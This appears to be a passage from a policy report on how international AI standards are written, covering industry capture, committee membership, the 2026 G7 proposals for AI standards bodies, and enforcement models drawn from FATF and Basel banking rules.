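Since the paper appeared, SC 42 has grown from 39 participating members in August 2024 to 51 by November 2025, which strengthens its claim to breadth. The institutes launched their international network in San Francisco in November 2024, with Kenya among the ten founding members. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and the United States renamed its own CAISI, both dropping the word "safety". That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Shared measurement is one of the tasks the paper suggested the Seoul group would do well, but it doesn't amount to writing standards together.

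China set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, which gives the Americans a more obvious partner than they had when the paper came out. The paper expressed hope that preparations for that month's AI summit in Paris would provide political support, but the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

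A body set up by a UN agency can also have a narrow membership. In July 2026, ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as co-chairs. Benioff said it would bring together people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy and "represent communities", according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). The commissioners meet once a year and issue calls to action, but they write no standards and cannot bind anyone.

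IT Edge News' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists the 44 founding members:

- 27 come from companies or investment funds, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and China's ZTE.
- 8 are heads of state or ministers.
- 6 come from intergovernmental bodies such as ITU, UNESCO and the WTO.
- 2 lead non-profits: the B Team, a group that business leaders founded, and the Human Technology Foundation.
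- 1 heads GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators.

No member represents a university or a human rights group. During the launch week, 37 organisations and 11 individuals protested in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and many groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They reminded ITU that it had spent two decades promoting internet governance in which civil society and academics take part alongside states and companies. They wrote that AI forums too often invite such groups only to observe, or to comment after others have set the priorities.

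The signatories asked for independent seats on the commission and a permanent channel for outside expertise. They also wanted ITU to explain how the commission relates to the UN's other AI initiatives. They praised the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva the same week, for its efforts to include them, and did not object to the UN as a whole.

Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from those whom AI harms. If she is right, leaving these groups out makes the commission less effective as well as less representative.

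On 30 June, the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* page listed civil society among the groups the commission brought together. By 19 August, the commission had removed civil society from the list and added that new commissioners would join and broaden the range of perspectives. Nothing on the page links the change to the letter, but the shorter list describes the founding members more accurately.

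The commission's narrow membership does less harm than the same membership would in JTC 21, because the commission writes no rules. But company executives hold several of its seats, and one of its three focus areas is the "appropriate level and sources of intervention" for responsible AI, meaning how far anyone should regulate AI companies.

Stokel-Walker reports that the US and Chinese governments are also absent. None of the eight national leaders and ministers comes from a G7 country. The governments with the most power over leading AI developers have therefore promised nothing through the commission. The commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. Stokel-Walker points out that a quarter of the world is still offline. That shows the limits of advocacy, but it is weak evidence against the Broadband Commission, which never had the money or power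 to build networks itself.

### Chinese leadership in ITU's standards work

Chinese companies and institutions were prominent in the summit's standards sessions. In March 2025, ITU had adopted Recommendation F.748.44, which its supporters present as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is now leading the supporters' effort to turn the standard into a testing system, which they describe as global public infrastructure.

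ITU also started two focus groups, which do preparatory work for standards but can't adopt them. One covers embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). It has Chinese leaders and will next meet in Hangzhou. The other covers verifying an AI agent's identity, and has support from Huawei and China Mobile but also from the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments.

China did this without extra votes. Arnaud Taddei of the chip company Broadcom, who chairs ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues "have planned it, they have organized themselves". The 2024 paper on safety institutes reports another reason for Western absence. Critics have accused ITU of lax procedures that let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and some large US companies have left, taking with them people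 who could have challenged those proposals.

ITU does well on formal participation, since almost every state has a vote. Its procedure is more doubtful, especially where few independent experts attend. A benchmark has little effect unless regulators or buyers adopt it, but developing countries often adopt ITU Recommendations because they lack the staff to write their own. If they adopt F.748.44, Chinese researchers will have helped decide what counts as a good model in markets where American and European companies also want to sell.

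### What a seat costs a poorer state

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Global Dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table" when he opened it, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). At the summit that followed, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, how poorer countries could have real power over AI's rules instead of a "performative seat". She conceded that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible".

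A small country's vote in SC 42 counts as much as a large one's, but taking part in the drafting before the vote is expensive. If an official makes two trips a year at $4,000 each, the travel alone costs about six times the $1,300 that CoSAI charges an agency from a developing economy. The official also needs months to learn the subject and read the drafts. A country without the money or staff time may end up voting on a text it had no part in writing.

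Free admission removes only part of the cost of attending. ITU introduced a fee for its 2026 summit but waived it for member states and civil society organisations, whose delegates still needed funding for flights and hotels in Geneva.

The AI for Good commission represents Africa better than it represents civil society. Whitehead (2026) counts eight African seats in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*. Four belong to the governments of Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, which is half the seats held by national leaders and ministers. The eight presumably also include the African heads of UNESCO and the WTO, who have to serve all of their organizations' members.

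A coalition may be the cheapest place for a poorer state to take part in drafting. An engineer in Nairobi can comment on a CoSAI draft online without travelling or paying a fee, but the Kenyan government would have to pay for a vote on the result. Scharpf described the underlying problem in economic policy, where a decision can be fully legitimate in one country and harm another that had no part in making it. A Kenyan bank that uses an American model is in a similar position when American suppliers decide which security checks are enough.

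Plans to widen participation tend to schedule it late. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) sets out five phases for standards bodies, with faster standards development second and broader representation fifth. Phases can overlap, but if standards bodies follow that order strictly, newcomers will again arrive after others have set the priorities.

### Who may read the standard

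ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC sell most of their standards, so a small company or a patient group usually has to buy one before it can read it and object. CoSAI's guides, ITU's Recommendations and ETSI's standards are free to download. Coalitions therefore give the public easier access to their texts than the best-known formal bodies do. The 2024 paper identifies an opportunity here for safety institutes too, since they don't depend on income from sales.

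European law has begun to open harmonised standards to the public. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice overturned that decision in case C-588/21 P. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

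The Court's reasoning should apply to EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission has cited for the AI Act. But the Court didn't abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to put every text online. Its reasoning gives no right to read ordinary SC 42 standards, which have no such legal effect in the EU.

ISO and IEC have responded with a legal challenge, case T-631/24. Their concern is understandable, because the most valuable standards are often those that companies need for legal compliance, and if these become free, somebody else has to pay for the secretariats. Lewis and colleagues think the dispute puts the whole funding model in doubt. Governments could replace the lost sales revenue with public money, which would let citizens freely read rules that affect them. Higher membership fees would be a worse substitute, because they would keep out the poorer participants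 that these bodies already struggle to attract.

### When a government lends its name

A government that joins a coalition may give it authority it has not earned. Companies writing without a government partner have to persuade readers with the quality of their advice. Once a ministry is listed as a partner, readers will assume that someone has looked after the public interest, even if the ministry contributed little to the text.

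The authority a coalition's guide gains from government participation can last. *Standardization Cycles* (2012) compares the spread of Microsoft's Windows software with that of international accounting standards, and finds that input and output legitimacy influence each other over time. Similarly, buyers could adopt a coalition's guide partly because a government took part, and its wide use could then become a reason to keep it. A ministry that later found the guide biased would have to criticize a document with its own name on it.

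One argument for joining is that companies will write the guide anyway. Customers will put it in contracts and courts may look at it, whether or not a ministry approved it. An official may be the only participant with nothing to sell, and the only one to ask how a small hospital without security staff is supposed to follow the advice. Staying away can also leave the work to others. The ITU continued its work on AI after some American companies left, and Chinese organisations now lead much of it.

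Governments have more reason to take part when their officials can change the text. A ministry can avoid most of the risk of lending its name to CoSAI by sending an engineer to improve a draft without becoming a sponsor or endorsing the result. The risk is greater with the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had published no voting rules for its government partners by September.

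## Industry capture: how it happens, the evidence and the safeguards

Company engineers write much of the best advice on AI security, so their presence on a committee is weak evidence of industry capture. Before a ministry endorses a text, it needs a way to tell useful expertise from bias.

### A definition that an official can test

In the classic statement of capture, the economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him and argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. But Stigler's claim is too general to help an official judge a particular clause of a standard.

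Daniel Carpenter and David Moss offer a narrower definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). In their account, capture repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it therefore has to show three things:

1. The rule departs from the public interest.
2. The departure favours the industry.
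3. The industry's influence caused it.

Suppose a draft standard tells AI suppliers to notify hospitals of a break-in within three days, but the final text requires this only "where appropriate". Patients lose some protection and suppliers save money. If the change followed suppliers' objections and nobody gave another good reason for it, all three conditions for capture probably hold. If hospitals had asked for the change because they were getting too many trivial notices, it would not be capture, even though suppliers benefited.

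The definition also excludes honest expert advice. A Google engineer who explains that a proposed filter doesn't stop prompt injection may save a committee from adopting a useless rule. Her employer may gain too, but others can test the filter to check whether she is right.

Cause is the hardest of the three to prove. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not be corrupt, so there may be no bribe or secret meeting to discover. A weak rule could also arise without any lobbying. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, argues in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* that policymakers hesitate to impose rules that might drive investment away.

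Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule at all, from weak capture, where the rule still helps but less than it should. A ministry that finds a mild bias in a security guide may therefore do better to correct the bias than to reject the guide.

### Six mechanisms and their signs

Industry influence begins with the choice of topics. A committee can't write a rule on a subject it never takes up, and nobody has to justify the omission. CoSAI's charter, for instance, leaves out the use of models to write malware, which may be a sensible division of labour. Officials can check for capture by comparing a body's work programme with the incidents that national agencies handle, and looking for subjects that would cost suppliers money and are repeatedly dropped from the programme.

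Committees also need data, and often only the developer has any on an unreleased model. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane et al., 2026) cites research on how AI companies can skew the evidence, for example by publishing only some of their internal studies or choosing which outsiders to work with. Tracing each number in a draft to its source can reveal this. If every threshold comes from tests by one or two developers that nobody else can repeat, the committee is taking the industry's word for the numbers, though they may still be right.

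Industry capture is most visible, at least to people in the room, when companies supply the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated JTC 21 in *Bias baked in* (2025). One expert told the group about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions, and it turned out that "they all have the same line manager". Participants hear each speaker's name and country but not who pays them. An official who sees the same wording in comments from several countries should ask where it came from.

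People also move between jobs in government and industry. Birhane and colleagues found ten news articles about such moves, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the articles, an official held a stake in a company while in public office. Hiring from industry can give a government knowledge it needs. The warning sign is an official who keeps working on a standard while negotiating a job with a company it covers, or who abruptly drops an objection shortly before leaving.

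Some requirements cost incumbents nothing because incumbents already meet them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can offer it as the starting point, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that standards that are tied to one company's tools, or expensive to follow, can shut out small firms and act as trade barriers. An official should be suspicious of a clause that prescribes a method when it could specify a result, especially if the method matches one supplier's manual. Small firms can usually estimate what complying with the clause would cost them.

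Finally, companies can offer a voluntary code to forestall a law. A coalition publishes the code while lawmakers are drafting a bill, then cites it as a reason to wait. The official will see this argument in the coalition's reply to the consultation, and can ask how many members follow the code, who checks that they do, and what happens to members that don't.

### What two studies of AI companies measured

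Birhane and colleagues set out to map these tactics. Seven experts met weekly for about ten months, and the team compiled a list of 27 mechanisms from news reports and earlier research. It then applied the list to 100 articles, 25 drawn at random from a set the experts had collected and 75 sampled from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

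Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and settled on 249 instances of the mechanisms. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained no mechanism.

The team also found that 49 of the 100 articles reported arguments in support of industry's position. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape came next, with 15, followed by appeals to the national interest, such as winning an "AI race", and then competitiveness, with 12. Officials will recognise all four from consultation replies, and each can be a fair point in a particular case.

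These figures describe news coverage and depend heavily on which articles the team chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. The coders' low initial agreement suggests that a different pair might have reached different totals, even if discussion removed simple mistakes.

Some of the 27 mechanisms also fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition. For example, a company that ignores a privacy law breaks a rule without changing it. The list also includes "standard setting in consortia", meaning that consortia dictate practices without other relevant stakeholders. This describes how a standard was written, but not whether it harms anyone. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its causes, so their list is more useful as a checklist than as a way to judge whether any coalition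 has been captured.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American policy for general-purpose AI. Wei was a fellow at RAND, a US research institute. The table shows the number of interviews in which each channel of influence came up.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
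| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over research | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Their answers are a good reason to watch the choice of topics at least as closely as the votes. But they cover only what 17 people had noticed or feared, and the most successful influence may go unnoticed.

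### Who sits on JTC 21

Committee membership is easier to check than motives, but even the membership figures are disputed. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of 143 people involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) came from civil society.

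CEN and CENELEC publish no membership list, so the group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others whom colleagues had named. It could not confirm every claim. The Commission told it at the time that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU put the number at more than 300 later that year. The committee has since grown to more than a thousand experts, so the count is incomplete and out of date. Consultants may also be more likely than civil servants to mention such work online, though the group saw no reason to assume this bias.

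The count is better evidence of dominance by industry than of dominance by large American technology companies. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American firms, roughly as many as came from civil society. The case against the largest companies depends more on the interviews. One official on a national AI committee said that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations, although the rules require them to present the agreed national position.

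In January 2025, the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority. A year later, it gave the European Ombudsman a different account, citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness had launched the questionnaire in March 2025. The results are on a members-only platform, and the Commission did not say how many people had answered.

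How consultants are classified may explain much of the gap. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count of 143 people, company employees alone make up 38 per cent. If the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, 62 per cent of the group would have counted as non-industry.

The national committees matter too, because they decide how their countries vote. By the group's count, more than half of the committee members in France, Britain and the Netherlands came from industry. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

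### Counting seats by employer and by funder

A ministry can run a similar check on any committee, but it needs to count the members in two ways. If 20 people are writing a security standard for companies that supply AI systems, the ministry would first sort them by employer, then count how many work for an AI supplier or depend on one for money.

| Employer | Seats | Seats with supplier money |
|---|---|---|
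| AI suppliers | 6 | 6 |
| Companies that use AI | 3 | 0 |
| Consultancies | 4 | 3 |
| Universities | 4 | 2 |
| Civil society groups | 2 | 1 |
| Government | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Supplier employees hold 6 of the 20 seats, or 30 per cent, just under the one-third limit that the American National Standards Institute normally applies to safety-related standards. Suppliers have funding links to 12 seats, or 60 per cent.

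These links differ in strength. Suppliers pay the three consultants to attend, while the two academics work in departments that receive supplier grants and may never have met the suppliers. If the ministry counts only employees and paid consultants, suppliers have 9 seats, or 45 per cent, which is still above the limit. The ministry should record all three figures and then read the standard itself, because an unbalanced committee can still write a fair one.

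*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that at least nine academic and civil society members of an EU expert group on AI ethics belonged to institutions with financial ties to large technology companies. Counting members by employer would have classed all nine as representing the public interest. Public funding should get the same scrutiny, because the EU pays much of the cost of the consumer and trade union experts on JTC 21, which may make them slower to criticise the Commission.

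### Open models as a test case

The Open Secure AI Alliance's appeal to treat open models as defensive assets is a useful test case for industry capture because its members would clearly gain if governments agreed. NVIDIA could sell more chips, and another partner, SpaceXAI, plans to release the weights of its Grok models.

It is much less clear whether the public would lose, since open models help both defenders and attackers. In its announcement, NVIDIA proposed pairing openness with rigorous evaluation and clear rules against malicious misuse, which leaves room for mandatory tests. The appeal is also public and names its supporters, and so far it is ordinary lobbying.

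Capture could occur if, at the Alliance's request, a ministry exempted open models from tests that closed models must pass, even though its own testers had found the same dangers in both. The ministry can protect itself by writing down its reasons before it decides. If the only evidence on file is the Hugging Face break-in, which the Alliance's supporters chose, the ministry should look for cases where an open model helped the attacker.

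Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest. Tight limits on open weights would rid OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, of cheap competitors. Dario Amodei may well be right to call for mandatory safety tests of all AI models, but the tests would burden a small laboratory that gives its model away more than they would burden Anthropic. A ministry that listened only to the Forum's members could become biased towards restricting open weights.

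Rival coalitions can therefore expose each other's weak arguments, but only if their members really disagree on the point at issue, both sides put their case to the same official, and that official can test their claims. The debate over open weights meets the first condition fairly well, although Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the Forum and the Alliance.

On other questions, the rivals want much the same thing. Makers of open and closed models would all prefer limited liability, and they all gain if customers do more of the security work, so objections to a guide that shifts this work onto customers have to come from hospitals, insurers or a regulator.

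### The argument that good design can manage capture

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes a strong case for leaving much of AI governance to private standards. It argues that private standards outperform traditional regulation because several approaches can compete, the people who build the technology write the rules, revisions come faster, and the standards apply across borders. The paper compares standards with regulation as it exists, since no ideal regulator is available. For example, governments struggle to hire AI specialists when private salaries for new PhDs can reach $800,000.

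They accept that capture is a danger. A large firm may shape a standard to raise its rivals' costs, and participants with less expertise may not notice. But they argue that well-funded interests also influence public regulators, citing a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups. They add that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers want different things, which makes it harder for any one group to dominate.

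Mueller and Yoo argue that companies have a reason to stay in a standards body and compromise rather than move to whichever one asks least of them. In their thought experiment, industry leaves for a lenient body while academics and civil society stay behind and write a stricter standard. Companies that chose the lenient text would then face public anger and perhaps a new law.

That answer works only if somebody notices. The public might follow a dispute over AI and children, but few people will compare two standards for storing model weights. The abandoned participants would also need money and technical knowledge to write a rival standard, and Mueller and Yoo admit that such participants often lack these.

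Their answer also depends on government, which they want to keep in the background. They call the threat of regulation one of the most powerful forces against weak standards, citing economic research on companies' voluntary environmental measures. The threat is credible only if a ministry can recognise a weak standard and write a better rule. A ministry that leaves all the expertise to industry can do neither, and companies will soon learn this.

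Mueller and Yoo defend open bodies with many kinds of participants. Their argument gives little support to the Frontier Model Forum, which admits only developers. CoSAI is closer to the kind of body they defend, although it charges for most of its votes.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Birhane and colleagues cite the OECD's 2017 advice on policy capture, which recommends involving diverse groups, opening up information, strengthening outside control and setting codes of conduct. They concede that campaigns against the influence of tobacco, drug and oil companies often fell short. There is even less evidence on AI standards, but JTC 21 has tried or debated several of the main safeguards.

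The easiest safeguard is to publish who sits on a committee, who employs them and, for consultants, which clients pay for the work. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation, and the Commission said it held no list of affiliations. A few national bodies do publish their members, which let Corporate Europe Observatory count them, so disclosure is practicable. Nobody has shown that it improves the resulting text, but it lets outsiders use published affiliations instead of inferring them from LinkedIn profiles.

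The Commission declined to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict. It argued that such a rule would bar AI suppliers from JTC 21 and deprive the committee of needed expertise. That is a good reason not to exclude suppliers, but it doesn't justify exempting them from disclosing their interests, because disclosure would not deprive the committee of any expertise. The Commission said only that publishing the membership would require someone to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

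Public money can bring in people whom industry would not pay for. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year, for standards work of all kinds, to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. The small-business group leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead the one on inclusiveness. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had improved protection for fundamental rights in the drafts, though this is their own assessment. The four funded organisations still have no vote.

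Voting rules could give civil society groups more weight. Mueller and Yoo explain that if civil society members made up 15 per cent of a committee, the usual definition of consensus would let the committee approve a text over the objections of most of them, provided it had made a genuine effort to resolve their concerns. They suggest requiring consensus within each stakeholder group. This would protect minorities, but it would also let any group, including suppliers, block a standard. ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, has an elaborate structure for balancing its stakeholders but still attracts complaints that the companies selling domain names have too much influence.

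The best evidence supports review by people who did not write the text. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42 said that large American companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard for SC 42 and was also the editor for the European version. But ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said that under the ISO definition, a company could have weighed those rights against its profits.

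The mismatch may have been unintentional, since ISO/IEC 42001 was published before the Act was final. Either way, the Commission's review prevented a text that suited industry from becoming the route to legal compliance. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute also delayed the work by more than a year.

Reviewers need independence as well as skill. For earlier standards, the Commission used the consultancy EY, which works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21. For AI it used its own staff, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fitted together. A small ministry could probably afford one or two such reviewers. Wei and colleagues also recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society.

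An outside watchdog such as the European Ombudsman can examine how rules and standards are made. In November 2025, the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had reopened laws on sustainability, farming and migration under outside pressure (Euronews, 2025). The Ombudsman had opened an inquiry into AI standards in September 2025, putting 13 questions to the Commission and asking to see the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission replied in February 2026, but the Ombudsman did not call for more openness until November 2026, about a month after companies could start relying on EN 18286.

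## Making a standard binding

Even a good standard helps little if companies can ignore it, but making standards binding also increases the harm done by biased ones. In June 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked the G7 governments for international AI standards but said much less about who would enforce them.

### The offer at Evian

The request came at a working lunch on 17 June, during the G7 summit in Evian, France. Reporters could not attend, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports the main remarks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to set accepted standards for testing models, assess their risks impartially and help governments work together. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged democracies not to "splinter".

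Canada supported the idea of a US-led coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). An OpenAI official told Semafor that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board coordinates financial regulators but can't compel them to act.

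The other governments were more urgently concerned about access to the most advanced models. Quartz (2026) reported that US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had taken effect on 12 June, and that Anthropic had withdrawn both worldwide. After the lunch, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that agreed standards could be a "pathway" to continued access, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). President Macron of France expected progress on access within weeks, and the G7 Research Group mentions reports of a US-led "trusted partner" programme. The same day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made a rival proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation open to every country.

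### From a supervised watchdog to a private one

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July, models his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that polices American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of the money for Hassabis's body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

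The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit those models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule would also cover foreign and open models, but exempt any model below the frontier. Hassabis hoped that other countries would later build on the American system to create shared standards.

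The three executives disagreed about how much power the government should have. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Altman preferred a US-led international body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets as leverage.

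Hassabis's version got furthest in Washington. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would have supervised the new body. Fortune (2026) notes that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation.

That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA had publicly opposed it, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. By late September the three companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, which they hoped to launch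 by early 2027.

The authority would write standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had yet explained how the authority would enforce them. The comparison with FINRA fails on enforcement. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and an expelled broker loses its business. A developer that disliked a ruling by the new authority could leave and keep selling its models.

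### The Brookings reply

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published two weeks after the summit, argues that the G7 should accept the executives' proposal with two changes. Governments and civil society should help write the standards, with governments overseeing the process, and companies should have to comply. Without enforcement, it argues, the result would be "only a suggestion".

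The Brookings commentary also recommends adding standards of behaviour to the technical standards that make products work together. These would include fair access to computing power for smaller developers and audits of how companies treat competitors. Google and Meta are general donors to Brookings, which says this did not influence the piece, and the recommendations would hardly suit either company.

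Hassabis's July essay partly meets the demand for enforcement, since his tests would eventually decide who may sell in the American market. It does less to meet the demand for participation. His board has places for technical experts and open-source developers, but he mentions none for patients, consumers or other governments.

Brookings bases its case for enforcement on two precedents from finance. They work quite differently, so a ministry that wants to copy one needs to know which institutions it would have to build.

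### How the Financial Action Task Force puts pressure on states

G7 leaders founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone. It relies on countries reviewing each other:

1. FATF publishes 40 recommendations, which more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow.
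2. Experts from other countries study a country's laws and visit it to see how well they work in practice.
3. FATF's members debate the experts' report, and FATF publishes the ratings.
4. A country with serious gaps usually gets about a year to make progress on them.
5. If it doesn't do enough, FATF can put it on a public "grey list" for closer monitoring. The worst cases go on a "black list", and FATF calls on its members to protect themselves against them.

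Banks then apply most of the pressure by asking customers from a listed country more questions, charging them more or dropping them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

A Financial Action Task Force (FATF) listing hurts because almost every country needs foreign banks, but it is a weaker threat to a country whose own banks everyone else needs. In 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but never put it on a list.

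### How Basel rules become national law

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted international payments. Brookings wrongly credits G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 financial crisis. After that crisis, the committee wrote Basel III, a stricter set of rules published in 2010.

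In the Basel Committee, central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on minimum rules for banks, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The committee has no legal power over banks, so each jurisdiction writes the rules into its own law. A national supervisor then applies them, and can stop a bank from paying dividends or, as a last resort, take away its licence.

The Basel capital standards work through regulators that already had staff, inspectors and control over licences. Governments also had a reason to act together, because a country that alone required its banks to hold more capital would put them at a disadvantage.

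No one has such power over a country that doesn't adopt the rules faithfully. In 2014 the committee judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, but the EU faced no penalty.

 The EU has since twice postponed its version of the rules on trading risk, partly because other large jurisdictions were late with theirs.

### Does AI have an equivalent sanction?

The executives at Evian had in mind using access to the best models to enforce security standards. Washington showed in June that it can withdraw that access within days. The threat of losing access can push countries that use AI to adopt rules, but it puts little pressure on the countries and companies that build it. If an American developer stored its models carelessly, for example, cutting off a Portuguese hospital would punish a customer and leave the developer's storage unchanged.

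It is also controlled by one government. FATF's members decide together whom to list, whereas the United States can grant or refuse access on its own, for reasons that may have nothing to do with a standard. Open-weight models weaken the threat further.

Denying market access is a better sanction because it affects the developer directly. The EU and the United States are each large enough to use it alone. A smaller country that shut out a developer would probably hurt its own businesses more than the developer, but a group of such countries could adopt the same standard at the same time, as bank supervisors do. They would first need regulators with the staff and legal power to refuse a model, and few countries have such regulators.

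### What one government can do by itself

A government doesn't have to wait for a G7 agreement. It has at least four ways to give a standard force at home.

| Tool | Who must comply | What a breach can cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing the standard in a regulation | Every company the regulation covers | Fines or exclusion from the market | The cited version goes out of date |
| Purchasing conditions | Suppliers that want the contract | The contract, and damages for false claims | No effect on companies that don't sell to government |
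| Audit duties | Companies above a size set in law | Whatever penalty the law sets | The audit is only as strict as the text behind it |
| Liability | Companies whose products cause harm | Compensation | It works only after the harm, and victims must sue |

Citing a standard in a regulation reaches the most companies. But when an American agency does this, it adopts one particular edition, and later revisions have no force until the agency changes the regulation. This is awkward for a protocol that changes several times a year, though tolerable for a standard on industrial pumps. An agency can reduce the problem by putting only the lasting duties in the regulation and leaving the details to guidance.

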